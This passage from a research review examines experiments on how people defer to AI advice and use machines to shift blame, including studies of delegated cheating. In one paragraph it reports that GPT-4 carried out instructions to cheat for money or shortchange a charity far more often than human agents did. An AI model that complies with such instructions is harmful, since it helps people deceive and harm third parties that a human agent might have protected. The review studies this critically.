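The remaining errors may still be consistent with efficient delegation. In the first experiment, half of the assistant's answers were right, while people without it solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Someone who copied every answer would have done slightly better than the average person working alone, with much less effort, so relying on the assistant was defensible even for someone who knew about the rigging.

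Individual errors, however, were often easy to catch. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not $1.10 as the problem states. Participants probably did not know that half of the answers were wrong, because Shaw and Nave hid the rigging and people who had used chatbots before could reasonably have expected this one to do better. Had they known, they would have had good reason to check the sum, especially with a bonus at stake.

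The participants' confidence also suggests that they were mistaken about the assistant. In the first experiment, those with access to it reported an average confidence of 77.0 percent in their answers, against 65.3 percent for those without it. In the third, participants were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. People who knowingly gave up accuracy to save effort should have been less sure of their answers. Those who trusted AI more also adopted more wrong answers, though Shaw and Nave asked about trust only after the puzzles.

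Shaw and Nave argue that if people deferred because they thought the assistant was accurate, feedback should have weakened deference. It did, but participants had little chance to learn, since someone who consulted the assistant on three puzzles might have seen it fail only once or twice. A direct warning may correct people's beliefs faster. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a series of experiments in which non-experts did a simulated medical task, and a warning made them adopt less of the AI system's bias. But a warning can also make people pay more attention, so this result does not prove that false beliefs led them to adopt the bias.

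Mistaken beliefs are also too convenient an explanation. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants how accurate they thought the assistant was, and a participant who copied its answers without thinking about accuracy would have produced the same data. If every error can be attributed to a sincere false belief, errors cannot be evidence against efficient delegation. In a stricter test, researchers would tell participants how accurate the machine is.

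### When people know how accurate the machine is

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran such a test with 1,501 American adults. Each participant judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true and could look things up online. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate judgments improved their chances in a $20 lottery. With every statement, they saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that it was true. Agarwal and colleagues had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements rated at 80 percent were true. They explained this to the participants and checked that they understood it.

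Participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI system rated it certain to be true than when the system gave it a 50 percent chance of being true. Spending less effort when the system gives a more certain answer is consistent with efficient delegation, but a perfectly efficient person would have spent almost no time on the statements about which the system was certain.

Participants also deferred too little. When the AI system gave a 50 percent probability that a statement was true, their own research was useful, and they classified 62 percent of the statements correctly. But when the probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have been right more often by choosing the more likely answer. In a second stage of the experiment, people who saw a probability of 24 percent classified 73 percent of the statements correctly. They could have classified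 76 percent correctly by answering "false" every time.

These people put in effort and became less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence in what participants had found out for themselves, not to distrust of the AI system. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29 percent were true. False beliefs about a machine can make people defer to it too much, but this kind of overconfidence can make them defer too little.

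Professionals make similar mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing AI predictions to radiologists did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

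Psychologists have disagreed for years about whether people generally like advice from machines. As Shaw and Nave recount, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, a pattern they called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a human's that is common in structured tasks.

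The two findings are compatible, since someone can prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it after a mistake. Neither preference by itself shows whether people defer too much or too little, because that depends on how accurate the people and the algorithm are. Someone who likes an algorithm may still give it too little weight, and abandoning it after one mistake may be right if the mistake revealed a serious fault.

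In the fact-checking experiment, participants' answers varied with the AI's estimates, but they would have been more accurate if they had followed its confident estimates more closely. People respond too weakly to new information in many economic experiments, including ones without AI, so this result need not reflect a prejudice against machines.

The right amount of deference also changes as machines improve. Agarwal and colleagues ran the fact-checking experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, even the best division of labour between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI. Checking that was worthwhile in 2024 could therefore be a waste of time two years later, and people who learned from an older system's mistakes may be slow to notice.

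### A colleague's mark and a machine's mark

To measure how much people defer to a machine because it is a machine, researchers can compare how they respond to the same advice from a machine and from a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each labelled as correct or incorrect, and a preliminary mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers learned that a colleague had given this mark, and others that an algorithm had. The mark was always three points off, either too harsh for a student with four correct answers, who deserved an 8, or too lenient for a student with one, who deserved a 2.

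The teachers then gave their own marks. When the preliminary mark was too harsh, their marks were off from the correct one by an average of 1.38 points if the preliminary mark came from a colleague and 1.58 if it came from an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 percent, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. When the preliminary mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

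Saved effort cannot explain why teachers deferred more to the algorithm's harsh mark than to a colleague's, because counting the correct answers took the same few seconds in both cases. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the teachers' views of how able and responsible the grader was. Their evidence is weak. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have been justifying their marks. They also rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to it because they thought it was more able.

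Unlike solving a maze, grading can hurt someone else, because a student suffers when a mark is too low. The teachers gave the algorithm extra deference only when its mark was too low. Moral disengagement could produce this pattern if teachers found it easier to leave an unfair mark in place when a machine had given it. But the student was imaginary, and the experiment did not vary who would take the blame. The teachers may instead have associated strictness with competence, as Goulas and colleagues suggest.

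Most of the teachers' error remained when the harsh mark came from a colleague instead of a machine. Their final marks were still off by almost half of the original three points, although they could have worked out the correct mark by counting to four. In offices too, some apparent deference to software may be reluctance to change any decision that somebody has already made.

Efficient delegation predicts the direction of most of these results better than their size. People check more when checking is easy or accuracy is rewarded, but they still follow some bad advice they could have caught and reject some good advice that would have saved them work. In the first puzzle experiment, people adopted 80% of the wrong answers they received, even though no one's rent money was at stake. So if a supervisor finds that caseworkers confirmed wrong fraud flags, that alone is not evidence that they were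 escaping guilt.

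## Experiments that vary who can be blamed

If people delegate only because it is efficient, changing who can be blamed should not affect whether they delegate. Researchers tested this first with human delegates, and those results are clearer than the results with machines.

### Handing a decision to another person

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair division, with 5 points each, or an unfair one, with 9 each for the first two players and 1 each for the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. In some sessions, one of the other two players could then give up a point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

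The second player had no information that the first lacked, and the unfair division paid both equally, so the usual economic reasons for delegating were absent. First players still delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it was not. When a second player chose the unfair division, the others punished mainly that player and hardly punished the one who had delegated.

Delegating was also the most profitable choice. About 40 percent of second players chose the unfair division, so a first player who delegated could expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment. First players who chose the unfair division themselves received 9 points before punishment, so they must have lost at least 2.4 more points to punishment than those who delegated. In other groups that played ten rounds, first players delegated more and more, and the other players did not learn to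 punish them for it.

These players were avoiding blame that would have cost them money, and delegating may not have made them feel any less guilty. In a version of the game closer to automation, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair division 40 percent of the time. This moved some of the blame away from the first player, but less than delegating to a person did.

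People also blame delegates who have no real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013) let the player in charge delegate to an intermediary who could only choose between two unfair divisions. Players who delegated lost less to punishment than those who acted directly, while the intermediary lost more than when the player in charge made the choice. A caseworker whose screen offers only bad options could be in a similar position, because they still have to select one.

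People can want someone else to decide even when they aren't greedy. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham ran experiments on business decisions, hotel bookings and meal orders. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else as when choosing for themselves.

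The participants cared little about expertise. Williams explains in the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) that they delegated even to people who knew nothing relevant, but did so less if they would remain officially responsible for the outcome. They also avoided delegating to people of lower status because, according to the World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016), they expected to be blamed for a subordinate's bad choice whoever was officially responsible.

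This is evidence against efficient delegation, because handing over a choice saves the same effort whoever is officially responsible. It also suggests that software should make a poor delegate. A fraud-detection program holds no rank, and no office can discipline it, so a caseworker who wants someone else to be responsible needs a person or organisation behind it, such as the contractor who built it.

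*Delegating Decisions*, by Steffel and Williams, reports eight later experiments in which people delegated difficult choices whether or not the choice was important and whether or not the delegate was an expert. The direct cause was the regret they expected to feel if they chose wrongly. Regret resembles the self-blame in Bandura's theory, but it doesn't require anyone to have broken a moral standard, as when someone bitterly regrets their choice of hotel.

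### Managers with a bad forecast

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested whether managers would use a machine this way. They asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to imagine running a business that makes walking aids. Each manager received a sales forecast for the coming year from a marketing expert or an AI system, and could adjust it before deciding how much to produce. The forecasts were identical, and the researchers made them deliberately bad by using a method unsuitable for sales that are growing.

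If sales differed from the final forecast by more than 10 percent, the company's board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. In half of the experimental conditions, a manager who left the advisor's forecast unchanged would not have to justify anything, however wrong the forecast turned out to be. Aschauer and colleagues call an advisor in these conditions "blamable".

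| Advisor | Managers | Average adjustment | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, not blamable | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Expert, blamable | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI system, not blamable | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI system, blamable | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers adjusted the human expert's forecast about half as much when they could blame the expert. They adjusted the AI system's forecast slightly more, on average, when they could blame the system. Managers therefore appear to have used the human expert, but not the AI system, to shift blame.

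One objection is that the managers who left the forecast alone were only avoiding the written justification. At most 67 cents of their pay depended on the forecast, so writing a short justification could easily have bothered them more than losing that money, and skipping it would be efficient delegation. Aschauer and colleagues reply that the exception saved the same amount of writing with either advisor, so people avoiding work should have treated both alike.

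The reply holds only if the difference between the expert and the AI system is real, and the groups are too small to be sure. Only 23 managers had an expert they could blame. If the type of advisor made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about one time in 17. The higher forecast error in that group could also be chance. Aschauer and colleagues also excluded 82 managers who had misunderstood the instructions, which left 87 with an advisor they could not blame and only 56 with one they could. If the groups started at about the same size, more people misunderstood the instructions with the exception, and those who remained may have differed from the managers in the other group. A better experiment would make everyone write a justification and vary only who had to sign it.

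The managers reported feeling less responsible with a blamable advisor of either kind, but they did not adjust the forecast any less when that advisor was the AI system. Feeling less responsible apparently did not make them defer to the AI, which counts against moral disengagement. The evidence is weak, though, because the task was hypothetical and harmed nobody outside a fictional company.

Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers avoided blaming the AI system because they doubted their superiors would accept it as a culprit. Managers who felt more comfortable with such systems adjusted the blamable AI system's forecast by 4.48 percent on average, while less comfortable managers adjusted it by 6.85 percent. This difference fits the explanation, but it comes from splitting 33 people into two groups.

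### Delegating a charitable donation

The managers saw a forecast before deciding what to do with it, but Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied people who gave a decision away without seeing any answer. In their two main experiments, 5,639 participants faced a choice between two real charities. By default, the researchers would donate $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. Participants could instead choose a $7 donation to provide vitamin A for seven children. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten.

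Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI system and others to another participant. They learned nothing about how their delegate would decide, and anyone who delegated would never find out which charity received the money.

In the first experiment, which had 800 participants, mostly students, 17 percent of those offered the AI system delegated, compared with 6.75 percent of those offered a person. In the second, which used larger samples from Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8 and 18.3 percent. Reluctance to burden a stranger did not fully explain the difference. In a further check, Hüholt and Szech told some participants that the other person had already chosen and would not have to do anything. Of these, 11.6 percent delegated, compared with 11 percent of those offered a person without this notice and 18.6 percent of those offered the AI system.

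In the second experiment, half of the participants knew that the choice was hypothetical. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should delegate more when a child's health really depends on the choice. All participants also rated how well AI can make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to the AI system | 29.7% | 25.9% |
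| Delegated to a person | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI by people offered the AI system | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI by people offered a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to the AI system and less willing to delegate to a person. They also raised the ratings of AI, but only among people who could delegate to it. Hüholt and Szech conclude that participants adopted a motivated belief. Participants wanted to avoid a real responsibility, and they knew so little about the AI system that they could persuade themselves it would choose well. They would find this harder to believe of a random participant, who had read the same two pages about the charities.

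The ratings are the best evidence for this interpretation. The experiment randomly assigned who faced a real donation and who was offered the AI system, so the higher ratings do not simply reflect an existing preference for AI. But participants with a reason to think well of AI rated it only 0.17 standard deviations higher, and their average rating was still below the midpoint of the scale.

Participants also gave the ratings after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have been justifying their choice. This probably explains only part of the rise. People who delegated to the AI system rated AI about 1.1 points higher than those who could have delegated to it but didn't. Even if delegating caused that entire gap, the 3.8-percentage-point increase in delegation would account for only about 0.04 of the 0.18-point rise in the average rating.

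The delegation rates themselves have a simpler explanation. Choosing well matters more when children's health is really at stake, so someone who sincerely expects the AI system to choose better than they would should be keener to use it, and someone who expects a stranger to choose worse should be less keen to rely on one. That would produce the first two rows of the table without anyone trying to avoid responsibility. It would not explain why the ratings rose, unless people think more carefully and more favourably about AI when the decision has real consequences.

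Saved effort does not explain the pattern. Participants in the real version could delegate to avoid choosing between the charities under a 20-second countdown, while those in the hypothetical version never had to choose. That could have encouraged people to delegate real decisions, but it should have increased delegation to both kinds of delegate, and delegation to a person fell.

Participants in the first experiment also explained their decisions in their own words. Of the roughly 68 people who delegated to the AI system, 44 percent said that it would make a better decision and 19 percent that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the roughly 27 who delegated to a person, 4 percent expected a better decision and 44 percent wanted to hand over responsibility. The AI system therefore attracted many more people who expected a better decision (about 30, compared with one for the person),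 but hardly any more who mentioned responsibility (about 13, compared with 12). The percentage who mentioned responsibility was lower for the AI system because more people delegated to it.

If these participants meant what they wrote, most of the additional delegation was efficient by their own standards. Hüholt and Szech interpret the answers as self-justification because participants did not explain what would make the AI system better. They also found in the second experiment that people were more willing to cite responsibility as a reason when the donation was hypothetical, perhaps because it was easier to admit. Self-justification is possible, but if answers about responsibility count as support for the theory and answers about accuracy count as hidden support, no answer could count against it. The case for motivated belief therefore has to rest on the small rise in ratings.

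The participants' faith in the AI system was misplaced in one respect. Hüholt and Szech had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated people whom hardly anyone expected to choose better.

### Whether other people accept the excuse

Delegating to a machine protects people from blame only if others accept the delegation as an excuse. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was either a fellow participant or an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did, and everyone saw a chart of the possible delegates' results. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and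 set the amount in advance for each possible outcome.

After a wrong answer, participants gave an average of €1.30 to someone who had delegated to the algorithm and 85 cents to someone who had relied on their own work. When the delegate was a person, the averages were 83 cents for delegating and 73 cents for relying on one's own work, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had cost someone a bonus still received a reward on average, and delegating to the algorithm increased it by 44 cents. Feier and colleagues did not test whether this increase was reliably larger than the 10 cents for delegating to a person, so their results are only weak evidence that delegating to a machine protects people from blame better than delegating to a person does.

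Participants did not clearly seek out this protection. 56 percent delegated when they could use the algorithm, compared with 46 percent when they could use a person. With so few participants, this gap of 10 percentage points could be chance, although it is as large as the gap in the first charity experiment.

Participants' doubts about their own accuracy mattered more. For each additional mistake they thought they had made, their odds of delegating rose by about half. They gave these estimates after delegating, so they might have exaggerated their mistakes to justify the decision. But they could earn €5 for a correct estimate, and those who had made more mistakes did estimate more. So when people can see how accurate a delegate is, they seem to delegate much as efficient delegation predicts.

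In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy studied public blame by asking Americans about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions, an algorithm had recommended probation and the judge followed it. In others, it had recommended prison and the judge overruled it. Other versions had advice from a probation officer, from both the officer and the algorithm, or from nobody.

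If following an algorithm protects people from blame, participants should blame a judge less for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, and more for overruling it. In the first study, which used two national samples, participants blamed the judge slightly more in both cases than when the judge decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale for following the algorithm and about 6 percent for overruling it. These increases did not reliably differ, and advice from the probation officer had similar effects. In the second study, with 1,423 people, neither following nor overruling the algorithm reliably changed the blame.

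Some respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame placed on the judge. Ozer and colleagues found signs that respondents thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm was failing to do the judge's own job. When the judge had overruled the algorithm, respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least.

In the extended acceptance rule, this means that the relief from following a machine and the extra blame for overriding it would both be close to zero, at least with the public. The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk-assessment programs because the programs reduced their personal risk may have overestimated the protection. But the respondents were strangers reading a short story, and a judge may worry more about a superior or a newspaper. A caseworker's supervisor could also react differently,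 because the supervisor may have chosen the software.

### Whether people feel less responsible themselves

Experiments disagree about whether a machine makes people feel less responsible, partly because they put people in different relationships to it.

Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel had participants share a decision about dividing money with either another person or a machine. The conference abstract *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reported that the type of partner strongly affected perceived responsibility. But the working paper *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) and the later journal article (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reported no effect on responsibility or guilt. The type of partner also made little difference to what people chose. The later versions deserve more weight, but finding equal guilt with either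 partner doesn't show whether people feel less guilty sharing a decision with a machine than deciding alone.

In the charity experiments of Hüholt and Szech, people who had delegated reported less responsibility than those who had chosen for themselves. On a five-point scale, the gap was about 0.76 points with a human delegate and one point with the AI system. This looks like the effect that moral disengagement requires, but Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that people who already felt less responsible may have been more inclined to delegate.

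People who work alongside an AI system may feel more responsible than they would with a human colleague. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues ran four studies for *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), in which a total of about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team that approved bank loans. The team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned 7 to 14 more points to a human whose teammate was an AI system than to one whose teammate was a person, even when they imagined being that human.

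Nyilasy and colleagues attribute part of the effect to a belief that AI systems have less freedom to choose their actions. They argue that it is strong enough to overcome people's usual tendency to excuse themselves. That conclusion goes too far, because participants had nothing to lose by admitting fault for an imaginary loan. They also had to divide a fixed total of responsibility, so any share they did not assign to the AI system went to the human. Someone who thinks that software cannot be responsible for anything would have to assign all of it to the human, even if they felt no guiltier than if they had worked alone.

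People do sometimes hold software responsible, though. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they firmly regarded the assistants as tools. More active assistants received more credit than blame.

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people in Britain to imagine being a new employee whose report had disappointed a client. Participants felt more regret when they imagined having used an AI tool for help than when they imagined having asked a senior analyst. They blamed the AI tool less than the analyst, which added to their regret about having chosen it. So if people delegate to avoid regret, as they did in the experiments of Steffel and Williams, an AI tool should often serve that purpose less well than a person.

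The extra regret was smaller when colleagues or superiors normally used the AI tool, and participants felt more regret when they had gone against the usual practice, whether that was to use the tool or not. A caseworker could therefore feel safer following the software in an office where everyone else does, but the comfort would come from doing what colleagues do rather than from having a machine to blame.

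A caseworker who confirms a flag shares the work with software, as the human in the bank team did. The available evidence suggests that sharing the work relieves people of less guilt than handing over the whole decision, if it relieves them of any. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who imagined the harm or caused it only on paper. Participants have more at stake in experiments where they delegate cheating to a machine, because they can gain by doing something they know is wrong.

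### Making people answer for their decisions

Researchers can also keep the machine the same and hold participants accountable. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues did not find a clear effect of this kind in pilots, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable for a flight.

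The improvement fits several explanations. Having to answer for mistakes makes accuracy more valuable, so an efficient delegator should check more. It may also make people who had stopped paying attention start again, and it gives people who fear blame a reason to be right. But the improvement would be hard to explain if people followed wrong instructions mainly because they expected the machine to take the blame, since an experimenter who demands accuracy is unlikely to accept that excuse only some of the time.

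There is also some evidence that people defer more when they must justify disagreeing. Aschauer and colleagues cite research by Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin, who found that forecasters made fewer and smaller changes to a recommended forecast if they had to explain each change in writing. The forecasters may have feared blame, but they may just as well have wanted to avoid the extra writing. Aschauer and colleagues also cite a study by Stout and colleagues, which found that people who expected to have to justify their decisions preferred to let software make travel arrangements for them.

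An office that wants caseworkers to check doubtful flags could review a random sample of all decisions and ask for the same short explanation whether the caseworker confirmed the flag or overrode it. Confirming a flag would then take as much paperwork as overriding it, and a caseworker who stopped an honest claimant's rent money would have to give a better reason than the flag.

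## Experiments in which following the machine harms someone

Most people think it is wrong to lie for money, shortchange a stranger or refuse someone a loan because of their race. Experiments that tempt people to do these things through a machine are the most direct tests of moral disengagement, because the participants have something to excuse. They are also good tests of efficient delegation, because the wrong choice often takes as much effort as the right one.

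### Cheating with and without a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to lie for money. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35 points, so claiming the maximum of 60 earned 25 cents more than reporting honestly.

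In the first experiment, which had 597 American participants, some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them one of three ways to instruct it:

- Rules: the participant stated which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- Training data: the participant chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The reports in the first set were accurate, those in the second were sometimes too high, and those in the third were always six.
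- A goal: the participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second experiment had 801 participants and differed mainly in that using the machine was optional. About half of those who could delegate did so. The table shows roughly how many people were completely honest, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The machine figures in the right-hand column cover only people who chose to delegate.

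| How people reported | Honest, delegation compulsory | Honest, delegation optional |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 95% (90–98) | 95% (93–99) |
| Machine with rules | 75% (67–81) | 75% (67–84) |
| Machine with training data | 50% (43–60) | 50% (37–58) |
| Machine with a goal | 15% (8–19) | 15% (10–25) |

Dishonest people could choose the machine in order to cheat when delegation was optional, but not when it was compulsory. In the compulsory version, participants were randomly assigned to use a machine or not, so the groups should have been about equally honest to begin with. Something about instructing a machine must have led people to cheat who would not have done so in person.

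Efficient delegation does not explain this. Participants who had to delegate were not choosing to save effort, and telling the machine to report a one as a one takes no longer than telling it to report a six. Nobody needed the machine's expertise to read a die, either. Köbis and colleagues argue instead that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction, such as turning a dial towards "profit", helps them avoid this because they never have to spell out a lie.

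That argument does not explain the drop from 95 to 75 percent among people who wrote rules, because those rules did spell out each lie. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop. One possible reason is that people who reported in person had to decide whether to lie after every roll, while those who wrote rules decided only once.

The figure of 15 percent also overstates how much the dial increased dishonesty, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. Someone who picked a position at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for someone who picked at random from three sets of training data. However, Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of the share of honest people, so their way of counting does not fully explain the effect.

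People did not appear to seek out the chance to cheat indirectly, though they may use an excuse when one is available. About half of participants delegated whichever method they had, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when they could use training data or a goal. In later experiments, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, as did most of those who had cheated.

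### Whether vagueness is the excuse

If people cheat more with a dial because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do, showing them what it will do should make them more honest. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested this with 788 people, all of whom used the dial. Half of them could see in advance what the machine would report at each position. Separately, the researchers relabeled the dial for half of the participants to run from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating".

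| | Average position (1 = honest, 7 = most inflated) | Fully honest | Most inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 4.09 | 22% | 24% |
| Preview | 4.28 | 20% | 27% |
| "Accuracy" and "profit" | 4.80 | 11% | 31% |
| "Honesty" and "cheating" | 3.56 | 30% | 20% |

The preview did not reduce cheating, although people used it. They tried an average of 7.5 positions before settling on one, compared with 2.8 without the preview, and they predicted their earnings more accurately. The labels made a large difference. Their effect looks more like Bandura's euphemistic labelling, which works just as well without a machine, than like displacement of responsibility onto a machine. Explaining a fraud score in great detail might therefore not make caseworkers in a benefits office any more reluctant to confirm a doubtful flag.

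Some participants may not have needed an excuse. In a paid experiment, "maximize profit" can sound like an invitation, and people rated high settings as more acceptable when the dial had that label. Anyone who sincerely thought the researchers were offering them the money was not violating their own standards. Others did not need a euphemism, since one in five people chose the highest setting even when the label was "maximize cheating".

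Reported guilt was low throughout, and neither the labels nor the preview changed it. This does not settle whether participants were morally disengaged. People who would have felt guilty about "cheating" probably chose honesty instead, so guilt might not rise under that blunter label even if the milder one helped people disengage. Köbis and colleagues also asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers.

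### Cheating through a machine or a person

Delegating to another person can also make cheating easier, so the comparison with reporting in person does not show whether delegating to a machine has a distinct effect. Köbis and colleagues therefore asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a machine and once for a human agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than they asked the human agent to.

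In another version, cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had a machine or a human agent declare their income. A 35 percent tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross, which most participants strongly supported. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent. The difference is statistically reliable but much smaller than the differences between the ways of instructing a machine. If machines make people feel less responsible, the effect here was to lower the intended declaration by about two cents for every dollar earned.

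Whether the agent was a machine mattered more when people could choose their agent. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw how various agents had reported dice rolls and chose one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, but were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. They may have felt less guilty about using a dishonest machine, or they may have trusted the machine to keep cheating but thought a person might decide to be honest.

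*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, an article on the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that GPT-4 carried out instructions to cheat as much as possible more often than human agents did. In the dice task, GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time and human agents 42 percent, although the humans earned a bonus for complying. In the tax task, the figures were 61 and 26 percent. The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. But the results illustrate how a machine can increase harm without making anyone feel less responsible, because it can replace people who would have refused.

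All of these participants told a machine what to do, whereas the invented caseworker receives a recommendation from one. The participants are more like the manager who asks a contractor for software that will "maximise recovered money" and lets the software determine whose payments to stop.

### A delegate that only costs time

Someone who delegates for efficiency should not involve a machine that takes extra time and contributes nothing useful. Tontrup and Sprigman offered people roughly this choice in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Each participant divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a code needed for the payment. Using ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35 percent of participants chose it, and they gave the recipient significantly less than the others did.

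Under the acceptance rule, saving effort is a reason to follow a machine, but here the machine added effort. It also could not make the division more accurate, because there was no correct answer. Hüholt and Szech's participants could tell themselves that an AI system would choose the better charity, but that is a poor excuse for using one to pass on a payment code.

Some participants may have wanted ChatGPT's opinion on what was fair, or found it easier to be mean to a recipient they did not deal with directly. Tontrup and Sprigman therefore included a control condition in which a plain computer program replaced ChatGPT. The steps were identical, so the program put the same distance between the participant and the recipient, but it did not seem to be an agent that could take responsibility. The comparison is meant to isolate the effect of seeming to be such an agent, but it cannot remove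 every other difference. For example, ChatGPT is also more fun to try, which could explain why people spent time on it but not why they then gave less.

The lower transfers are harder to interpret because participants chose whether to involve the AI. People who already meant to keep most of the money may have been more willing to use it, in which case the AI did not cause them to give less. Tontrup and Sprigman's results partly answer this objection, because participants with a generous disposition were more likely to involve the AI than selfish ones were.

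But even generous people are sometimes tempted to keep the money. The people who wanted an excuse might have been those who felt tempted that day, and they might have given little even without one. To find out whether the AI itself reduces giving, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use it, as Köbis and colleagues did in their first experiment.

Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman take this as a sign that people use AI to shed responsibility. Moral disengagement predicts this pattern, but people might also have assigned the AI responsibility to justify having used it. Another possibility is that participants wanted to avoid blame and, because the AI contacted the recipient, may have hoped the recipient would blame it for a small payment.

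The result seems to conflict with that of Kirchkamp and Strobel, whose participants felt no less guilty when they shared a decision about dividing money with a machine instead of a person. The two results may be compatible if only some people find a machine a convincing excuse. Only those people will use the machine when they have a choice, but when researchers assign it to everyone, a change in a minority may be too small to detect.

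### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their self-image by remaining ignorant of the harm they do. Dana, Weber and Kuang named this behaviour "moral wiggle room" in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* defines it as selectively avoiding information in a morally ambiguous situation, which can license selfish behaviour. In the game associated with their work, a player can find out for free how a choice affects someone else's payoff, or choose without looking. Players who take the larger payment without looking can hope that it hurt nobody, whereas knowing that it hurt someone would make them look greedy, even to themselves.

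An AI system creates a similar opportunity when its prediction and its explanation come separately. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real $10,000 loans. The study had 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They reviewed pairs of unemployed applicants who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, the AI system predicted a less than 10 percent chance of default for one applicant and a more than 90 percent chance for the other. Participants could follow the system and approve only the safer loan, or override it and approve both.

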